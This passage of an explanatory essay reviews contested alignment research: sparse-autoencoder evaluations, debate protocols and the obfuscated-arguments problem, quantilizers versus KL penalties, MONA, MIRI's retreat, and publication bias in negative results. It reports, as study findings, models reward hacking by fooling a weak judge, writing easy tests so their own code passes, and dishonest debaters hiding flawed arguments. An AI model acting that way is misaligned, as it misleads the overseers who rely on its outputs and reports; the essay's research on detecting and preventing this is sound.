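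The page also gives the wrong date, December 2024, for Gemma Scope 2, a large set of SAEs that DeepMind released for other researchers. DeepMind published the set in December 2025, and Google did not release Gemma 3, the model it was made for, until March 2025. With the correct date, readers could see that DeepMind was still releasing SAEs nine months after the post.

### Other tests with known concepts

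In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probing more broadly. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a news headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they used one part of the data to pick the best of five ordinary methods and another part to measure its performance. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the choices, so that any improvement would show what a practitioner gains from having SAEs available.

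The researchers made the tasks hard because they expected SAEs to help most where ordinary probes did poorly. In some runs the probes were trained on as few as two examples, and in others up to half the labels were wrong. Other runs used data in which one class was rare, or test data from a different source than the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

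*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, describes how promising results for SAE probes kept disappearing when the researchers improved the ordinary methods they compared them with. At first, the SAE probes used only the last token of a text and won 2.2% of comparisons. When they could use every token, they won 19.6%. That fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the ordinary methods access to every token as well.

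A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post raised much the same objection as Marks. An ideal SAE could lose if a task depended on many small concepts at once, or on concepts that the model represents most clearly in a different layer from the one used for every task. The reply said that the choice of layer might favor ordinary probes somewhat, but probably didn't make a big difference. It also acknowledged that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features.

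This study and DeepMind's agree, but they are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both studies relied mainly on the same public set of SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a model from another company. A tool that counted the two papers as independent results would overstate the evidence against SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also noted in its preprint version that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical uses of SAEs.

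The evidence on steering has changed more. *AxBench* (2025), which appeared two months before DeepMind's post, introduced a standard test in which a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept, such as baseball, into its answer. Another language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating lowers it sharply and a single zero makes it zero. SAEs did worse than several simpler methods, and asking the model to mention the concept worked best.

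Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) suspected that poor labels were part of the problem. The earlier test had used feature labels written by a language model and had turned up every feature by the same amount. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, and chose a separate strength for each feature. Their SAEs came close to the published score of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting.

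The earlier test had therefore measured SAEs together with their labels and settings, and the labels were partly to blame for the poor result. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching features, and their selection included a check for features likely to steer well, so their result doesn't describe the typical feature. They also needed labeled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't require it. Their subtitle, which says SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", suggests a fuller reversal than they achieved, since prompting is about as simple as a baseline can be. A tool that judged papers by their titles would have recorded a negative result for SAEs in 2025 and a positive one in 2026.

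### Can the tests tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find real concepts. So that they would know the correct answer, they made artificial activations by combining 3,200 randomly chosen directions, about 20 at a time, and trained SAEs of the right size on them. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered at most 297 of the 3,200 directions (9%), nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the SAEs recovered three. Like the SAE in the two-number example, they had learned other ways to rebuild the activations.

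The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting values. In an automated test of interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which passages activate it. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 out of 1 on this test, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of changing single facts in the model.

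The result is weaker than it looks, because training could still turn each "near random" direction by up to about 37 degrees. Versions with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse at rebuilding activations and at changing facts, though about as well at probing. The artificial data also left out the connections between concepts that exist in real models. In a later version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues reported that one of the four SAE designs they tried had avoided the failure on artificial data. They described their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

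*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) gave more reasons to distrust the evaluations. It checked six measures from the field's standard collection of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. One removes the features linked to an irrelevant trait, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much bias disappears. The other removes the features linked to one category and checks whether the classifiers for other categories still work. At some settings, both measures gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained.

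The other measures were noisier than people had assumed. Chanin estimated, using a similar SAE, that two single scores on the probing test used by Korznikov and colleagues must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that either SAE is better.

Chanin found that the most reliable measure was the one built on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, which makes their negative result harder to dismiss. But even this measure was poor at distinguishing versions of the same SAE design. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that newer SAEs were hardly better than older ones, perhaps partly because the test could not detect small improvements.

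### Finding unknown concepts

The probing and steering tests all start with a concept that somebody has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this explains most of the disagreement. In their view, SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. *Position* suggests, for example, that health researchers could use SAEs to find unexpected factors that predict patients' outcomes. They first posted the argument in June 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

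The distinction is sensible, and Nanda had already told Marks that the best applications of SAEs were in discovery. But Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which studies had succeeded, so the fact that it fits those studies is only weak evidence for it. The existing comparisons are also less favorable to SAEs than the distinction suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find faults in their data, including sentences wrongly marked as grammatical, and then found the same faults with ordinary probes. The advantage of SAEs was that they made the patterns much easier to see.

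Anthropic uses SAEs for this kind of work, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which features were active. These features can point to broader tendencies in the model, such as showing signs of distress or recognizing that it is being tested. The researchers can then watch for the same features in other conversations.

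One practical problem is that an SAE analyzes one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of active features, many of them about grammar or particular words. A group in Anthropic's fellowship program therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a model had wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The active features in the ordinary SAE were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE had an active feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

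A language model judge chose the new features as the better description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the new features, against 95% with ordinary ones. Anthropic asked readers to treat the update like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The experiment shows that people at a leading company find SAEs worth using, but it compares one SAE with another, so it doesn't show that another method would have found less.

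### Which label fits when

No single label fits all three uses, and the right one has changed at different times for each.

| Date | Detecting known concepts | Steering | Finding unknown concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Little rigorous comparison | Loses to simpler methods | Promising, with little rigorous comparison |
| March 2025 | Loses to linear probes | Loses to simpler methods | Convenient, but simpler methods can match it in some cases |
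| February 2026 | Loses to linear probes | Loses to simpler methods | In doubt, because SAEs may miss most real concepts |
| May 2026 | Loses to linear probes | Close to LoRA with better labels, behind prompting | In doubt, and some of the tests are unreliable |
| June 2026 | Loses to linear probes | Close to LoRA with better labels, behind prompting | In use at Anthropic, without a comparison against other methods |

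Calling the whole direction "dead" was wrong at every one of these dates. An accurate short label in March 2025 would have been "worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent; DeepMind is giving it lower priority". This is longer than "SAEs don't work", but someone building a monitor would have known from it to use the linear probe, and someone looking for unknown concepts would not have concluded that they should stop.

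The table's last column most needs a new experiment. Researchers could hide several unusual behaviors in a model and give two teams the same time to find them, one with SAEs and one with the best other methods. If the SAE team repeatedly found no more than the other team, the case for giving up on SAEs would be much stronger.

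## Debate and other alignment ideas that were called abandoned

People doubted SAEs because simpler methods beat them. Debate, an older proposal for keeping AI systems honest, ran into a different problem in 2020, when two researchers working on it found a way for debaters to cheat that they couldn't prevent. Some people in alignment have since dismissed debate, while others have partly solved the problem.

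### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "AI safety via debate" in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent can show the judge the weak point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large code change, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The systems argue about the function, then about one step in it, and finally about which version of a library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

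Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates of this kind could in principle let a judge settle problems much too large for the judge to work through alone. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions. They had blocked several ways of cheating, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

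The simplest illustration is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, has any factors other than 1 and itself. A quick test shows that it does, but nobody is known to have factored it.

The honest debater reports the test result and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which. Someone who could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor could factor the number in at most about 1,024 halvings.

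The honest debater can only reply that the dishonest debater's argument must contain an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, those steps will almost certainly all be correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then defends it with another subclaim of the same kind. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support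 almost any conclusion.

They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would show whether it is flawed, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. But they called this a possible "important quantitative limitation", not a refutation, and left two ways forward. Researchers could look for a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or for reasons to trust what models learn from data without arguing each case.

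*The Field of AI Alignment*, a widely discussed forum post from late 2024, was less careful. It uses an imaginary debate researcher named Bob as its example of someone who produces tangible results without making progress on any likely bottleneck. One commenter replied that this was overconfident, since no theorem rules debate out and a mixture of imperfect methods might still work.

### The prover and the estimator

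Six months later, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presented new rules designed to make obfuscation useless. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover scores points for correctly identifying the estimator's mistakes, and later rounds count for more.

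A simplified version with one round shows why this helps. Suppose a dishonest prover divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows that exactly one range does, but not which, and so gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to bet against one of these figures, and gains or loses the distance between 0.9 and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, the expected gain is

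0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that it is too high also gives zero. Since the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, the false argument earns nothing.

The protocol also needs a condition called stability so that an honest prover can win. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A smaller ρ is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure.

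An honest prover may lose if it can't find a stable argument. The protocol's designers accept this because a dishonest prover still gains very little. They describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

### A research agenda and an unconvinced critic

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body where Irving was chief scientist, made debate one of its alignment team's research agendas. In 2025 the team sketched the argument a developer would need to show that an AI system trained by debate was safe enough to do research inside the company. The developer would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, reliable enough human judges, and evidence that the debaters were not avoiding good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. The team did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

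UK AISI also listed open problems for outside researchers. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* describes all existing debate protocols, including the new one, as insufficient in some way. According to the paper, most real arguments probably contain at least one unstable step. Independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but evidence that looks independent may come from a single source.

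In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes, who had reported the original problem, praised the mathematics but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. When Jacob Pfau of the institute's team asked why, Barnes answered that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 report. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated stops dishonest debaters from winning, but Barnes had always thought the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that also look obfuscated.

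Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. So they and Barnes differed little about what the paper proved. Barnes also found the title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version has the same title, although its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

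### What happened to debate in 2026

According to a footnote in that version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by the preprint's definition of stability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error. A tool that marked the obfuscation problem as solved when the preprint appeared would have relied on a faulty proof, and one that withdrew the result because of the error would have been wrong once the proof was fixed.

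The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second, Bob, can win by showing that the argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise, he picks one at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

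Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 do not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. If she supports each subclaim in the same way, through three levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 repeated debates would give him a 99% chance of catching her, while checking everything at the bottom would mean judging 99³, or 970,299, claims. If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, Bob can win by pointing out that a single false one overturns the majority.

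Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is about as efficient as possible if researchers treat human judgment as a black box that they can only query. This confirms part of Barnes's objection. Better rules alone cannot make debate efficient for unstable arguments, so further progress needs new assumptions about how people judge.

Researchers have meanwhile tested simpler forms of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit the critic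 to 150 words, because otherwise it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human judges to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI advisor did not help. Guessing would have given 50%, and the starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a wrong belief. Even after debate, the judges were far from reliable. Weaker AI judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

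Neither experiment used the prover-estimator rules or tested whether debaters would obfuscate. Irving had told Barnes that most experiments since 2020 were too weak to detect the problem.

Debate therefore fits "partial repair" better than "revival". Researchers have repaired the theory for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter are stable. Work on debate also never stopped, since other teams published experiments on it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but investment in it grew after 2025. In 2026 Irving and others from the institute's team helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to raise $100 million to $150 million initially and includes debate among its areas of interest. Its founders admit that they know of no approach highly likely to succeed by itself.

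### A list of "approximately" abandoned ideas

A user of an alignment forum asked which of the field's ideas had been "approximately" abandoned, and suggested six. When asked to clarify, the user said this meant ideas that people seemed to have dropped, not necessarily ones they were right to abandon. The replies mention coding agents and language models that write computer-checked proofs, which suggests that the thread dates from 2025 or 2026.

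| Idea | What it involves | Response in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Penalizing an AI system for large side effects | Apparently no defender |
| Quantilizers | Choosing at random among the better actions of a trusted source, instead of taking the best action available | Survive as a common part of training |
| Market making | One model predicts what a person will end up believing, and another offers arguments that change the prediction | No more abandoned than debate |
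| STEM AI | Training a model on science and engineering but not on human behavior | Developers may return to it |
| Microscope AI | Learning from what a model knows by studying its insides, instead of letting it act | Most people will turn to it when training looks dangerous |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A person and an AI system work toward the person's goal, which only the person knows at first | The right idea, but largely abandoned |

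The user who listed market making pointed out that it was only one post, so there was little to abandon. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still cites that post, which shows that researchers remember the idea but not that anyone is using it. Microscope AI is close to the current practice of using SAEs to look for unknown concepts, so counting only work under the old name would miss the most similar current work.

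Impact measures had doubters early on. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a grantmaker who had reservations about the approach and feared it would draw attention away from more promising work. These doubts did not end the work, because the grantmaker had asked trusted colleagues who disagreed, and recommended funding because they were excited about it. Without them, the grantmaker probably would not have done so.

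Calling cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as the assistance game, abandoned is the clearest mistake on the list if the thread dates from after early 2025. In an assistance game, the AI system has to work out a person's goal from their actions, which should make it cautious while it is unsure. For years, researchers could solve only tiny examples. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley published AssistanceZero, a method that combines planning with neural networks that predict the person's actions and goals. They tested it in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. This removed the computational obstacle, but it did not answer the thread's objection that assistance games are hard to protect against wrong assumptions about how people behave.

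One reply added myopia, which means training a system to care only about immediate results so that it has no reason to pursue long-term schemes. The writer thought developers were already doing this by accident, because they often reward a model for one answer at a time, but admitted that this might be out of date. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar introduced a deliberate version called MONA, which rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. In one test, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its program would pass, and MONA largely prevented this. Models trained with MONA miss out on strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good, so they may perform somewhat worse.

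### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

The most specific claim in the thread was that quantilizers survive in how companies train language models. Jessica Taylor, then at the research institute MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as a person's usual behavior. It ranks the actions by score, keeps a top share such as 10%, and picks from those at random in proportion to how often the trusted source would take them. With a 10% share, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

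When developers train a language model with rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives the standard formula:

score = reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result under this formula gives each reply a probability proportional to

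original probability × exp(reward / λ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this as updating the original model's beliefs on the evidence in the rewards. Both methods therefore start from behavior people trust and favor the better parts of it. But they handle a rare, very high score differently. In an invented example, a model has three possible replies, one of which fools the system that assigns the rewards.

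| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Quantilizer, top 10% | KL penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0% | 3.6% |
| Good | 9.9% | 3 | 99% | 8.0% |
| Fools the reward system | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 88.4% |

The quantilizer limits the bad reply to ten times its original probability, whatever its reward. The KL penalty has no fixed limit, so a large enough reward can overwhelm it. If the bad reply's reward were 4 instead of 10, the KL penalty would keep its probability under 2%. The penalty's protection therefore depends on how large the mistakes in the rewards can be, which developers often don't know in advance. Another weakness, raised in the reply in the thread, is that developers can train in stages and measure each stage against the one before it, so that a model moves a long way in small steps.

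According to the same reply, the resemblance is an accident, because developers added the penalty to stop models from producing nonsense. The history mostly supports this. RLHF Book traces the penalty to work on dialogue systems in 2017, before large language models, and without it training tends to make a model repeat a narrow set of outputs. However, some people also value the penalty for safety. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argued that staying close to existing data is an important protection if you doubt that people will ever give good feedback on hard tasks. The penalty appears to share an idea with quantilization but to have a separate origin. Its success shows that the shared idea is useful, but is not evidence for the stronger guarantee that made quantilizers attractive.

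### MIRI's retreat

MIRI spent years on the mathematics of agent foundations. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares, who was leading the institute in 2015, described its research that year as a search for what people still couldn't solve if the problem were much simpler. In 2020 MIRI announced that a newer program, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In early 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A comment on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes MIRI's current position as a slim hope that nobody builds superhuman AI until there are much smarter and wiser researchers, which could take centuries.

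A researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote that when the institute in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like MIRI's was doomed. The researcher still considered the goals of agent foundations essential and blamed the failure partly on MIRI itself, saying it had paid too little attention to earlier research, listened too much to its own members and been poorly organized. Someone who believes in the approach has a motive to blame the institute, but another group could avoid these faults.

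MIRI's loss of hope is still evidence about agent foundations, because few people had worked on it for longer. But much of that evidence concerns the time available. A mathematician who expects AI to progress more slowly than MIRI does, or who thinks AI can now speed up the mathematics, could accept MIRI's account of its own failures and keep working on agent foundations. Resolution's founders are betting that AI can speed up the mathematics. They list agent foundations among their interests and are investing heavily in having AI systems do research.

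## What negative results show, and which ones get published

Any negative result, like MIRI's failure, may be due to the idea or to the way people tested it. Researchers can use probability theory to work out how much a failure should lower their confidence in the idea, if they can estimate how often the test would miss a method that works.

### How far one failure should move belief

Suppose a research direction has a 30% chance of working, and a test of it comes out negative 95% of the time if it does not work. Suppose also that the test is weak and would miss a working method half the time. After a negative result, the chance that the direction works is

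(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.815 ≈ 18%

With a strong test, which would miss a working method only one time in ten, it is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4%

If the team ran the test so badly that it would miss a working method 95% of the time, the chance that the method works stays at about 30%, because the result would probably have been negative either way.

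The label "failed" alone fits all three cases, but they can call for different decisions. With the twenty-to-one losses from the earlier example, labeling a direction dead is worthwhile only when its chance of success is below about 4.8%. The chance is just under that threshold after the strong test, but almost four times the threshold after the weak one.

Several negative results from weak tests can together be strong evidence if the tests' errors are independent. Four negative results from the weak test would lower the chance to about 3%, which is lower than it would be after one negative result from the strong test. But if four teams use the same faulty training recipe, their results provide little more evidence than one result would.

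A training recipe can make a working method look like a failure. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a deepfake detector with extra components that analyze the frequencies in an image. The detector seemed to fall short because of how it was trained, and the problem went away when the researchers changed the whole training recipe. When they compared designs under the same recipe, they still found no detectable gain from the extra components, so that negative result probably does reflect the design.

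Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes sorting failures into three groups: flawed studies, sound studies that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. Many failures in alignment research probably belong in the third group, because a small team often tries a method once, on one model, and moves on.

### What the record leaves out

A tool can learn only from failures that somebody wrote down. Psychology offers a clear comparison because some of its journals accept registered reports, which means they decide whether to publish a study after reviewing its plan but before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered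 reports.

Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap is that registered reports reduce publication bias (the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones), false positives, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap. Announcing a plan in advance does not seem to be enough by itself, so the journal's promise to publish may matter more. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and the share of positive results was no lower in the preregistered ones.

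In medicine, researchers can sometimes count the unpublished studies, because regulators keep a list of trials. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) cites a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in print as positive. Of 24 negative trials, only 3 appeared as negative and another 5 appeared as positive after reframing, so the journals showed 42 positive trials and 3 negative ones.

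Journals are only part of the cause, because many failures never reach them. Lee cites a group of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. Lee also cites a review of 82 papers that applied machine learning to equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak baselines. Some of the published successes in such a field are therefore unnoticed failures.

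### How unpublished failures turn false claims into facts

Nissen and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when readers take such a record at face value. Researchers test one claim again and again. If the claim is false, each test still comes out positive with probability α. If it is true, each test comes out negative with probability β. Every positive result appears in print, but only a fraction of the negative ones do. Readers know α and β but don't correct for the missing results. After each publication they multiply the odds that the claim is true by

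- (1 − β) / α for a positive result
- β / (1 − α) for a negative result

They stop when they are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it. The factor for a negative result is the same as before, 0.5/0.95 for the weak test and 0.1/0.95 for the strong one.

Suppose 100 teams test a false claim, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. About 5 get a positive result by chance and 95 get a negative one. If all 5 positive results are published but only 5 of the negative ones are, readers see five papers on each side. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, but each negative one divides them by only 4.75. Readers who started at even odds would end up 99.8% sure that the claim is true.

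In the model, false claims usually become accepted facts if too few negative results are published. With a false positive rate (α) of 0.05, a false negative rate (β) of 0.4 and strict standards of evidence, a negative result has to be at least 20% as likely to be published as a positive one to prevent this. Requiring more evidence does not necessarily help, because the additional papers are selected with the same bias. Even publishing every result may not be enough if researchers adjust their analyses until something looks positive, so that the real false positive rate is 25% while readers assume 5%.

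The model seems reassuring about the risk of wrongly declaring a research direction dead, since true claims almost always end up accepted. The exception is a true claim that readers already consider unlikely, which can be rejected after one or two unlucky results. Many speculative alignment ideas start out seeming unlikely. The model also assumes that researchers keep testing a claim until they settle it, but Nissen and colleagues admit that real researchers lose interest and may abandon many claims.

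Publication habits can also change as an idea becomes popular. When evolutionary biologists proposed that more symmetrical animals are more attractive or mate more successfully, the first papers all reported strong effects. Negative results became more common later, probably because journals found them more interesting once the idea was established. In the model, this change prevents many false claims from becoming facts. But a tool that sorted the papers by year might report a sudden decline, even if the experiments had given mixed results from the start.

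### Two opposite mistakes

When failures go unpublished, a bad research direction can look promising. Chauhan (2026) measures this distortion in *Dead Science Walking* as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, the estimate is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. The 36% comes from a project that repeated 100 studies. Chauhan treats these numbers as rough, and a failed repetition doesn't prove the original claim false.

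One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In 2016, a large study across many laboratories found little support for it. An AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find seemingly strong evidence for the idea and could recommend it as a promising direction.

The opposite mistake is to treat silence as failure. A team may go silent because it has run out of funding, is working in private or is holding back results it considers dangerous. For illustration, suppose that 80% of directions that don't work go silent within two years, as do 50% of those that work. Silence should then lower a 30% chance of success to about 21%, a smaller drop than the weak test produced. A tool that counted silence as a strong negative result would lower it to 4%.

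### Where researchers can publish failures

Machine learning has some venues for negative results, mostly small ones. ICBINB ("I Can't Believe It's Not Better") ran a workshop at the ICLR conference in April 2026 and listed alignment among its topics. Papers from the previous year's workshop are in PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025), a permanent record that a tool can find. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which covers language technology, scheduled its seventh meeting for October 2026. Its organizers planned to ask, for each accepted paper, which work had first reported the positive result, so that everyone could discuss the two together. These links would also help a tool identify which claim a negative result counts against.

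In *Position* (2024), Karl and colleagues call for more negative results to be published. They found that some earlier efforts to publish them had faded. An online journal had seen little activity in recent years, and a special issue had no successor. They also think the failure of an established method is easier to publish than the failure of a new one. If so, the published record of failures is thinnest for new ideas, which also have the fewest other tests to judge them by.

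Criticism of published work often appears only on blogs and social media. In a different *Position* paper (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues want the big conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. Other papers have cited it nearly 14,000 times, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments around the internet, so a tool that reads only papers would probably miss it.

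Refutations also need checking. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who reported that a defense against attacks on AI systems was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

In alignment, researchers have mostly shared failures informally, as DeepMind's team did with its SAE results. The Alignment Journal is emerging as a more formal option. It began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors write that negative results "are in scope and we would like more of them", and mention impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason people can state. The proof that better rules alone cannot make debate efficient for unstable arguments would fit well. A post like DeepMind's might not, because the journal normally declines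 interpretability findings without a formal claim about what they can establish. Most failed experiments would therefore still have to be shared elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have measured publication bias in the alignment literature. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, an organizer gave low priority to accepting papers before their results are known. The organizer expected conceptual research to suffer less from publication bias than psychology does, and asked to hear from anyone who thought it was a serious problem in alignment research.

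A commenter there raised another possible distortion, saying that some people accuse safety researchers of selecting the most alarming examples of AI misbehavior. In such research, a model that behaves well is the negative result. Leaving those results out could make models look more dangerous than they are, just as leaving out negative results about methods makes the methods look too good.

### What a useful report contains

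ICBINB asks for the problem, the proposed solution, the outcome with figures, and an investigation of why the solution failed. Someone deciding whether to drop a direction also needs to know how strong the test was and what would justify another attempt. The example in this table is invented.

| Part of the report | Example: a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A detector trained on a small model will also catch a larger model's lies |
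| Strength of the test | The same procedure found a planted signal in 9 of 10 trial runs |
| Baseline | A second model that reads only the answers |
| Effort spent | Two people for three months, with 4 of 60 layers tested |
| Likely cause of failure | The larger model may represent lying in a layer the team did not test |
| What would reopen the question | A cheap way to search all 60 layers |

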